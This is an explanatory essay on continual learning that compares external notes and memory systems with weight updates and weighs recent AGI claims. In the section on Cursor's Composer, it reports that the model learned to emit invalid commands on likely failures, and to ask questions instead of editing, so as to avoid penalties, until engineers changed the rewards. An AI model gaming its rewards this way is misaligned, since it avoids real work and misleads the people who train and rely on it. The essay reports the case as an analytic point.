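External memory systems differ mainly in how they write and retrieve notes. After a task, the harness may save part of the record or ask the model to write down what it learned. When a similar task comes up, the harness or the model searches the notes by keyword or by meaning and selects a few.

A note can record a fact, such as the new tax rate, or a skill, meaning a procedure. Hou and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that writes each new skill as program code and can combine old skills to make new ones. They also describe MemoryBank, which strengthens important memories and lets others fade. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary.

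*Memento-Skills* gives a formula for what such a system does:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

- π is the probability that the whole system takes action *a* in situation *s*, given its memory *M*.
- μ is the probability that it retrieves a particular item *c* from memory.
- p is the probability that the frozen model takes the action after reading that item.
- Σ adds up the results over every item in memory.

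Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant has one note with the old tax rate and another with the new one. It retrieves the new note 80% of the time. The model applies the new rate 90% of the time after reading the new note, and never after reading the old one. The system then gets the rate right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of invoices. Deleting the old note, so that the system always retrieves the new one, would raise this to 90% without changing the model. The remaining errors happen after the model has read the right note, so reducing them would require a clearer note or a better model.

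### An experiment with a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job*, from July 2026, measured how much notes help when an agent repeats its work. Its three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. They released their data and harness so others could check their work.

The study used 97 tasks from the banking part of a benchmark called τ-bench. In each task, the agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-5.2, and makes changes to the bank's database. The agent doesn't know the bank's rules in advance and has to search about 700 policy documents for them. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state, which a program can check for all but one of the tasks.

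The agent attempted every task four times, finishing the first round of all 97 before it started the second. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from earlier conversations.
- With verdicts, it found out after each conversation whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could only make a note of what to avoid.
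- With corrections, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

In the last two conditions, the agent wrote its notes after the conversation, in the form "when the customer wants this, then do that". In later conversations, it had to decide for itself whether to search the notes. The table shows how many tasks the agent, running on Mistral Large, solved in each round. Anyone can download that model's weights.

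| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Verdicts | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Corrections | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Averaged over the four rounds, the success rate was 6.4% with no memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, averaged 24.8% with no memory and 39.7% with corrections. With corrections, it solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. The researchers didn't test it with verdicts because of the cost.

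The agent did not always keep what it had gained. With corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success in the next round only 65% of the time. The agent with no memory did so 61% of the time, only because some tasks were easy for it. Verdicts produced fewer successes, but the agent repeated 88% of those successes. Sonnet did better with corrections, repeating 83% of its successes, compared with 70% with no memory.

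Mistral Large never solved 65 of the 97 tasks with corrections, even though it received the correct actions after each failure, and Sonnet never solved 35. Part of the difficulty is applying information as well as finding it, since the best models still solved only about 40% of the benchmark's tasks when the relevant documents were in the prompt.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement was learning, because the agent saw each task four times and might have stored the answers. *Learning on the Job* responds that every conversation was different, that the agent never saw the customer's hidden goal, and that the notes also helped another model. Mistral Large averaged 28.9% with a finished set of Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. The second result is impressive because Sonnet was much the better model. But the notes had to copy the essential details of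 the correct actions word for word, so they could have helped another model just by giving it the answers.

The first round suggests that the learning was narrow. By its end, the agent had notes from nearly all the tasks, but it had done about as well as the agent with no memory. The researchers think this is because each task depended on its own rule, so there was little to carry over. With corrections, the agent was therefore like an assistant that remembers Monday's tax rate on Friday, which is useful but isn't evidence that a month of invoices would make the assistant a better bookkeeper.

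The verdicts are better evidence of learning from experience, because they didn't reveal the answer. They raised the success rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2. The gain was small even though the feedback was always correct, which feedback from real customers would not be. The researchers also ran each condition only once and tested only one kind of work.

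### When lessons should carry over

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks in which what an agent learns from earlier problems can help with later ones. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, some table names and column formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

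They ran each system with its history and again without it, so that each problem was a fresh start. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, improves by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, a gain of 25%. This calculation separates learning from ability, because a strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero.

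The simplest method kept the whole history in the context window. Another let the model keep a notepad. The researchers also tested two memory systems: Mem0, which automatically extracts and retrieves notes, and ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress long conversations.

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
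| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results only partly support this, since Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. Most of the figures also have margins of error of several points. The tasks were fairly short, at tens of problems each, and keeping everything in context is less practical for an assistant that works for a year.

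The agents had trouble giving up wrong or outdated beliefs, even when feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. GPT-5.4, given its whole history, adapted while conditions stayed the same, but when they changed, its earlier experience barely helped it on the next problem. On a task about interpreting studies of disease, the top-ranked system learned almost nothing, apparently because correlations in the data misled it.

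*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on longer work, using 120 professional jobs with five levels each. The agents keep their notes and skills from one job to the next while their weights stay frozen. In one job, the agent works as an engineer's assistant. It lists the bug fixes that affect an old chip design, tests them, adapts them, checks their security, and writes a notice for customers. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the levels and completing all five in 23.3% of the jobs.

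Those scores measure ability and learning together. To pass a level, an agent has to meet every criterion, about 27 on average, and if it fails, it also forfeits the later levels of that job. A low score could therefore mean that the agent didn't learn or that the work was hard. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 points, but some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone.

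### How notes go wrong

An agent can fail to use a skill it already has. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents often didn't load the expert-chosen skills for a task even when those skills were directly available. They did worse when the researchers added irrelevant skills, and worse still when they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Agents may also ignore information after retrieving it. In a pilot experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents failed to act on a correct fact in their context about half the time.

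Notes can also interfere with each other. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code and save instructions for later. Agents that kept a single memory for all types of task did no better than agents that never updated their memory, because lessons from one type hurt performance on others. Storing the lessons separately by type raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 in one comparison. *Memory as Belief* (2026) found that several memory methods did worse than no memory on some tasks, and suggests that they retrieved notes that were on topic but of little practical use.

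A mistaken note can do lasting damage because the agent may rely on it repeatedly. Hou and colleagues warn of a loop in which a bad retrieval leads to a bad action, and the agent then records the result as experience. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) at IBM report a related problem with combining agents' lessons into general guidelines. One guideline backfired even though many separate lessons supported it. Their software also lost track of where some guidelines had come from, which makes such errors harder to trace. They found that the right amount of memory depended on the model, so a setup that works for one model may not suit its successor.

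Rewriting notes too often can be harmful even if no single note is badly wrong. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly merged and rewrote its notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the model did worse than it did with no memory.

*SkillsBench* (2026) suggests that writing good instructions is harder for agents than following them. Expert-written skills raised agents' scores by 18 to 25 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote lowered their scores by 8 to 12 points compared with having none. Agents often didn't use the skills they had written, and some of those they did use contained confidently stated mistakes. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that agents' own procedures rarely improved their accuracy at investment work either.

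Most of these are probably engineering problems. The frozen models in *SkillsBench* could follow good instructions, so better instructions would help them without any change to their weights. Cheng and colleagues tested each new skill before storing it, and over 27 runs their agents stored 63 skills, none of which the researchers found to be harmful. But tests are easier to write for code than for many other kinds of work, such as deciding how to handle an awkward client. Memory may also take time to help. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents with memory did about as well at first as agents without it, and did better only as they worked through more tasks.

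### Limits that may be structural

Storing lessons outside the weights may itself limit how much a system can learn. Hou and colleagues distinguish two limits on context. First, the context window is always finite. An agent that read and wrote 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in ten days. Second, models use some parts of a long text better than others, so doubling the window doesn't double the information they can use. The second limit may shrink as models improve, but the first will remain in some form.

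Compaction gets around the window's limited length by discarding detail, and the agent can't always know which details will matter later. *Learning on the Job* cites a measurement in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the agent was supposed to follow. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an improvement after long effort and later undoes it because the summary left out the reason for it.

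The harness can keep the full record on disk, however, so the agent doesn't have to lose anything permanently. The window limits how much of the record the model can use at once. This hardly matters for looking up a tax rate, which takes one line. It matters more if a good decision depends on small clues from thousands of earlier cases, because any short selection of them may leave out too much.

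Some skills may also be impossible to put fully into words. An experienced bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is suspicious without being able to explain why, and a list of warning signs would capture only part of that ability. Sunehag describes how a chess expert grasps almost at once a position that a novice can understand only after long calculation. A good manual would not close that gap, and the novice would have to stop and consult it in every game. Relying on notes slows an agent in a similar way, because it has to find, read and apply them each time.

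In-context learning partly gets around this, because a model can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. The attention layer described earlier worked without the instruction "double it". An assistant could be given hundreds of past invoices, some of them fraudulent, instead of a list of warning signs. But those examples take up space in the context window every time, and the model has to keep benefiting as more are added, which the small models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* did not.

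Hou and colleagues conclude that memory and skills stored outside the weights already do some of what continual learning is meant to do, but don't yet replace it. They give three reasons: people still make many of the improvements, for example by editing an agent's rule files; systems that improve themselves are still immature and hard to evaluate; and what an agent learns in one setting is often difficult to use in another.

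The first two reasons describe the state of the technology, and the first applies less to recent systems, such as the agents in *Learning on the Job*, which wrote and revised their own notes without human editing. The third reason may be more fundamental. Notes in that experiment worked for a different model, but only on the same tasks, and first-round results showed no sign that they helped with new ones. None of the experiments settles whether better notes could eventually carry over more widely or whether that would require changing the weights.

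Whatever memory system it uses, a model with fixed weights can learn to do a task only if some text that fits in its context window would get it to do that task. Nobody knows how restrictive this limit is in practice. *SkillsBench* found that expert-written skills improved agents' performance while skills the agents wrote themselves reduced it, so those agents, at least, were still well short of the limit.

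## Must a general intelligence change its own weights?

Some researchers think that notes and context will never be enough, and that AGI will need weight-level learning. Their case often combines three claims:

- AGI requires lasting learning. What a system learns in January has to make it better at its work in June.
- Lasting learning requires changes to the weights.
- The system has to make those changes itself, without engineers who collect data and retrain it.

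These claims need different kinds of support. Whether AGI requires lasting learning depends mostly on the definition, while whether lasting learning requires weight changes is an empirical question. Whether a system has to make the changes itself depends partly on what counts as the system. A person can also accept one claim and reject another. For example, someone who thinks that AGI must learn on the job, but could do so by keeping good notes, has no objection to fixed weights.

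### An employee who improves for six months

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues for lasting learning from experience. Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce it. He rated them 5 out of 10 at tidying up transcripts, picking out clips and co-writing essays, but his main complaint was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, and he had no way to get a model to do the same. He therefore guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then.

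Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from one student to the next. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

The analogy makes notes look less useful than it should. Each of Patel's students starts fresh with only written instructions, whereas a model's harness can also give it earlier attempts and corrections. Playing the saxophone is also a physical skill, which is particularly hard to teach in writing. Patel's own experience with essays is a fairer example. After he rejected and rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions became good, but it lost its sense of his style when the session ended. If the harness included his rewritten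 paragraphs in the next session, at least some of that sense would presumably return. Patel doubts that summaries can preserve enough of it outside software engineering, where most of the work is already text.

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Daniel Miessler replies that these limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. He may be right about the quality of the drafts, which came from mid-2025 models. But when a skilled user gets better results each month by rewriting the instructions, the user is doing much of the learning.

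Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. That is a demanding test of lasting learning, but a system could pass it without changing its weights.

### A world too large for any finished model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument. Their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate and has to keep changing. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton says that "All learning is continual", so he finds the phrase "continual learning" odd.

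Suppose an assistant can store only one tax rate. The rate is 5% until the end of June and 8% after that, and the assistant prepares ten invoices a month. If it never changes the stored rate, it gets at most 60 of the year's 120 invoices right. If it starts with 5% and switches to 8% after its first mistake, it gets 119 right. A bigger memory could hold both rates, but not next year's rate, which nobody has decided yet.

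Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that building a bigger agent wouldn't avoid the problem. Earlier versions of the hypothesis put an explicit limit on the agent's capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as part of the environment it is trying to deal with, which constrains it whatever its capacity.

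This is a strong argument that some part of the system has to keep changing, but that part needn't be the weights. The assistant in the example gets 119 invoices right whether it stores the tax rate in a weight or in a text file. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed would also need to show that context and notes can't track the world well enough. The finite size of the context window gives some support to that claim, but a harness can change what the window contains.

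Sutton wants the weights to change. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design, in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, he thinks that language models can't learn on the job, however large they get, and that a new architecture will make them obsolete.

### Missing abilities and workarounds

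Demis Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in January 2026 that learning is "synonymous with intelligence". In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis says current systems still need continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He thinks this will probably take one or two breakthroughs, but he doesn't rule out that scaling up existing methods will be enough.

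Hassabis called Google's new personalisation feature "baby steps" and said he wanted something deeper than putting a user's data in the context window. Ideally, he said, the technique would change the model itself over time, but nobody had "cracked" it. "Ideally" suggests that he sees changing the weights as the best way to achieve lasting learning, which is a weaker claim than that AGI is impossible without it.

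His timeline has since shortened. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years, and in April he still listed continuous learning as unsolved, along with memory, reasoning and consistency. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports a later estimate of two to three years. The article attributes his confidence partly to progress with agents, so he may expect the remaining problems to be solved soon.

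The AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2025) writes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component. This is her impression of the field, not a survey result, and it doesn't show how many of those researchers think the weights have to change.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 zero for memory storage, test abilities separately because a system might get through a broader task using "compensatory strategies". Khoja and Hiscott apply this concern to long context windows. A model that can still see last week's conversation may appear to remember it, but they call this a "capability contortion" and say it becomes impractical over weeks or months.

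If so, a longer test should expose the workaround. A system that keeps everything in its context window may remember on Friday a tax rate it was given on Monday, but fail to recall it six months later, when the window is full. Testers could find this out without knowing how the system stores anything. If it still passed after six months, calling its memory a contortion would be much less persuasive. Khoja and Hiscott don't insist on weight changes either. They say the solution will "perhaps" take the form of durable weight updates.

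| Who | Does AGI require lasting learning? | Does that require weight changes? | Must the system make them itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Javed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patel | Yes | Suspects so | Yes |
| Hassabis | Yes | "Ideally" | Not stated |
| Khoja and Hiscott | Yes | "Perhaps" | Not stated |

Patel's answer in the last column comes from a later essay. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes him as saying that either models will soon learn on the job "in a self directed way" or AGI is not imminent.

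### Otto's notebook

The simplest reply is that definitions of AGI specify abilities and usually leave the mechanism open. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives a deeper reason to accept notes as memory. In its example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that because the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as she did before she thought about it.

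"The Extended Mind" sets conditions for counting an outside source of information as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds in it without checking. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down. An encyclopedia in a library would fail most of these conditions.

A harness that stores notes meets some of these conditions, because the notes are always attached and the system wrote many of them itself. But today's agents often fail to read their notes or act on them. If Otto ignored his notebook that often, the claim that it served as his memory would be much weaker. Better agents might use their notes as reliably as Otto uses his notebook.

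Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool doesn't become part of a mind just because the mind uses it constantly. That matters for a theory of the mind, but somebody judging a product that comes with its notes can count them as part of the system. A more serious limit is that the notebook gives Otto an address, which fits on one line, but not the ability to read, walk and find his way through a city, which he also needs. The example therefore supports using notes for facts, but it gives little reason to think that they can replace practice.

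### What Henry Molaison lost and kept

Another argument against requiring the ability to learn lastingly is that people can lose most of it and remain intelligent. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. But in 1957 Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could still hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him. If we count him as generally intelligent, it seems inconsistent to disqualify a model for the same impairment.

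But Molaison did not stop learning altogether. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he did not remember practising. His brain was therefore still changing in lasting ways, so he was not the human equivalent of a fixed-weight system.

A fixed-weight model with notes has almost the opposite impairment to Molaison's. It can look up what it did yesterday, but without the notes it is no more skilled than it was before. Molaison's case shows that a person can be intelligent without storing new facts, but not what general intelligence would be like in a system that stored nothing.

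His IQ score is also a poor guide to how well he could manage alone. An intelligence test takes an hour or two and requires almost nothing learned in the previous week. Molaison depended on his family and then on a nursing home. In 1968 Milner, Suzanne Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber described his job at a rehabilitation centre, where he mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display. He could not tell them what the job was or where he did it.

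Molaison's case is a good reply to anyone who says that nothing can be intelligent without lasting memory for facts. But it does little to show that a fixed-weight system meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires autonomy, because a system with Molaison's difficulties would need somebody to remember things for it.

### Why new training erases old abilities

If notes prove inadequate, the obvious alternative is to train the model on its experience. Catastrophic forgetting makes this difficult. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

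For example, suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its old task is to answer 1 when the input is (1, 0), which it does with weights of 1 and 0. Its new task is to answer 3 when the input is (1, 1).

- At first it answers 1 on the new task, which is too low by 2.
- One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 raises each weight by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the weights become 2 and 1.
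- The model now answers 3 on the new task, which is correct.
- On the old task it answers 2, which is wrong.

Weights of 1 and 2 would have been right for both tasks. Training did not reach them because the new example contained no information about the old task.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In this case it would give weights of 1 and 2. For a large language model, replay means choosing what to repeat from an enormous body of training text, and nobody can be sure in advance which abilities are at risk.

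Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change weights that matter to old tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed it in 2017. Training then tries to minimise

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

- L_new is the error on the new task.
- wᵢ* is the value that a weight had after the old task.
- Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight.
- λ (lambda) sets how strongly to protect the old task.

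The old task in the example uses only w₁, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. Training therefore penalizes changes to w₁ but not to w₂, so it settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and both answers are right. Few weights in a real network can change as freely as w₂. When most weights matter to some old ability, protecting them all leaves little room for new learning.

Sutton is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. That goes further than the published evidence for the algorithm. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to address a different problem, in which a network that trains for a long time gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. The algorithm restores that ability by replacing a small number of little-used units with fresh ones, but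 this doesn't by itself protect what the network already knows.

Learning in context and learning by changing weights may also help each other. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Chan proposed that a model that infers its task from context can make more targeted changes to its weights. If she is right, the best continual learner may need both kinds of learning.

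### Weights that change at different speeds

Google researchers have tried to build protection against forgetting into the network's structure. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with amnesia like Molaison's, who have their old memories and the immediate present but nothing in between. In a transformer, the attention layers respond to every new token, while the small networks between them stay the same after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace each of those small networks with a chain of networks that update at different rates. The fast ones soon forget, but the slower ones hold information for longer, so the model may be able to recover from them what a fast network has lost.

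They call the full design Hope. In one experiment, they modified Llama 3 models in this way and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. For comparison, they gave unmodified models the same extra training and let them learn only from context. The models then sorted text from three datasets into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of bank customer query. Hope was the most accurate on all three, ahead of in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation.

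A test with two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, more directly tested lasting learning. When the models learned one language at a time, in-context learning worked about as well as Hope or somewhat worse. When they had to learn the two languages one after the other and then translate both, in-context learning collapsed. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched in-context learning's results on each language alone.

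This is some of the best evidence that changing weights can help where context fails. But the comparison models had no notes. A harness that saved a glossary and a page of grammar for each language, and loaded the right set, might have avoided much of the collapse. The experiment shows that weight updates can beat plain in-context learning, but not that they are necessary.

Hope did not do better on every test. Behrouz and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch and tested them on finding items hidden in long texts. One version of Hope kept ordinary attention layers, and another replaced them with a memory that modifies its own weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for texts of about 16,000 tokens.

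| Item to find | Ordinary transformer | Hope with attention | Hope without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass-key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 78.2 |
| A long identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 24.8 |
| The right entry among several | 61.4 | 60.8 | 14.8 |

Without attention, Hope did much worse on three of the four tasks. Weights compress what a model has read, so they store exact identifiers poorly, whereas attention lets the model look back at the original text.

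Agents can also imitate fast and slow memory without changing their weights. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with a medium-term store of recent prompts and responses and a long-term store of those that were frequent or significant. In a test on 310 prompts, the system found a reusable answer for 47.7% of requests. Reusing answers saves computation, but it doesn't show that the agents learned to do anything new.

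### Weight changes that vanish with the document

The Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, whom Khoja and Hiscott quote, suggested in 2025 that a model could update its weights "even during the context". A method called test-time training does this. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add it to existing language models by letting one part of the network change while the model reads. In each small network that they adapt, they freeze two sets of weights and update the third after every chunk of text:

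W_new = W_old + η Σ v·z

Here z is the pattern of activity that a token produces in the network, v represents the tokens that come soon after it, η is the step size, and Σ adds up the products over the chunk. Both v and z are lists of numbers, and their product is a table with one number for each pair of entries. If a document contains "new rate" followed by "8%", the update links the two. When "new rate" appears again in a later chunk, the changed weights make "8%" more likely.

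Older methods trained the changing weights to reproduce the current token. Feng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training these weights to link each token to the next raises the score of the correct continuation and barely affects the scores of others, while the older target barely changes the correct continuation's score. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a similar training signal to update a small set of weights from the whole prompt before the model starts its answer.

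Feng and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained two copies on the same 35 billion extra tokens, so that the updates were the only difference. The table shows average accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and using information in long texts.

| Length of text in tokens | Fixed weights | Updated weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
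| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% | −0.5 |
| 32,000 | 88.7% | 89.3% | +0.6 |
| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% | +4.4 |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% | +2.2 |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% | +2.2 |

The updates helped with long texts, and two larger models improved by 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens. The advantage was largest at that length and half that size at the two longest lengths, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. At 256,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, both versions got most answers wrong.

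The method also resets the changed weights to their original values at the end of each document, so that information from one text doesn't leak into another. If Monday's and Friday's conversations are separate documents, the reset erases the new tax rate before Friday. Whether a model's weights change therefore doesn't determine whether its learning can last.

A developer could keep the changes, but old updates might then interfere with later ones, and each customer would need a separate set of changed weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* describes its method as a step towards continual learning, which seems fair with the caveat that its experiments measure the use of long texts. *Select-TTT* (October 2026), a follow-up, builds on the same arrangement of frozen and changing weights by making the updates more selective.

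### Who has to make the change?

Cursor's coding model, Composer, does keep its changes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company turns users' reactions into new weights as often as every five hours. Each cycle has the same steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
2. Its software turns their reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit.
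3. It calculates changes to all the weights and applies them.
4. It tests the new version to see whether any abilities have become much worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

In a comparison on live users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and the figures are Cursor's own, but they come from real work. Cursor also reported that its separate autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

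Composer is good evidence that a developer can feed experience back into the weights quickly without obvious damage. But it learns from all its users' reactions together, so it improves as a shared model and does not get to know one client as an employee would. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

Composer still doesn't meet Patel's "self directed" standard, because Cursor's engineers decide what counts as a reward and built the tests that each version has to pass. People don't entirely direct their own learning either. Nobody chooses which connections in the brain to strengthen, and a trainee bookkeeper has a supervisor who sets the work and corrects mistakes. But we can still ask how much outside help a system needs. A trainee doesn't need a team of engineers to design each lesson, and usually learns something even on a day without feedback.

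Cursor's experience also shows a risk in removing engineers' help. Composer sometimes has to issue commands to other software, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers found both problems and changed the rewards. A system that updated itself unattended on the same rewards would have kept reinforcing these ways of avoiding work.

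Self-updating would also make AGI claims harder to check. Chan points out that many evaluation and safety methods for AI systems assume a single static model. A test score might no longer apply after the model has updated itself.

The claim that an AGI must make its own changes therefore has the weakest support of the three. It follows if the definition requires a high degree of autonomy and counts retraining as outside help. If the retraining pipeline is part of the system, the question is how much of its work people still do.

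### An experiment that could decide

The people who want weight changes and the people who think notes are enough could settle much of their disagreement with the same experiment. It would start with several copies of one model and give each the same thousands of jobs from one client, with the same feedback, spread over months:

- One copy has fixed weights and no memory.
- One has fixed weights and writes its own notes.
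- One has fixed weights and gets notes from an expert who has watched it work.
- One updates its weights and has no notes.
- One does both.

All the copies would need a similar computing budget, since retraining a model and rereading long notes both cost money. A human newcomer doing the same jobs would show how much improvement to expect.

Testers would then give each copy new jobs that no stored answer covers, and check whether its performance is still rising after several months. They would also change some of the client's rules to see how quickly each copy stops following the old ones. To measure forgetting, they would retest unrelated abilities, such as drafting contracts.

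If the copies with notes kept up with the copies that changed their weights, it would be hard to argue that lasting learning requires weight changes. If they levelled off while the others kept improving at new jobs and retained their old abilities, the claim would look much stronger. The expert's notes matter because agents are often bad at writing instructions for themselves. If those notes closed the gap, the problem would be how agents write notes rather than their fixed weights. Even if the copies with notes clearly did worse, a better system of notes might still be possible, but after enough such results it would be reasonable to stop expecting one.

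The existing experiments do not fully compare a model that updates its weights with one that relies on notes. *Nested Learning* compares changing weights with in-context learning after equal training, but without notes and over short periods. It also omits a promising rival method whose costs were too different for a fair comparison. The simulated bank in *Learning on the Job* tested notes but not a model that updated its weights. A commercial test may come sooner than an academic one. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a start-up called Engram, which wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it knows the company as an employee of several years would. Its customers could also try the same model with good notes instead and see which they prefer.

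## Does the evidence on GPT-6 Astra support the claim?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of that kind on GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the AGI claims of September 2026. The published results mostly concern shorter tasks. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, which is the best evidence for the claim. But its work was as good as a professional's on only about one in five freelance projects, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of AGI.

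### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman made several versions of his claim. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now", but also that "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold" at around this time, which leaves open whether it has happened yet. He went further at the press briefing. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

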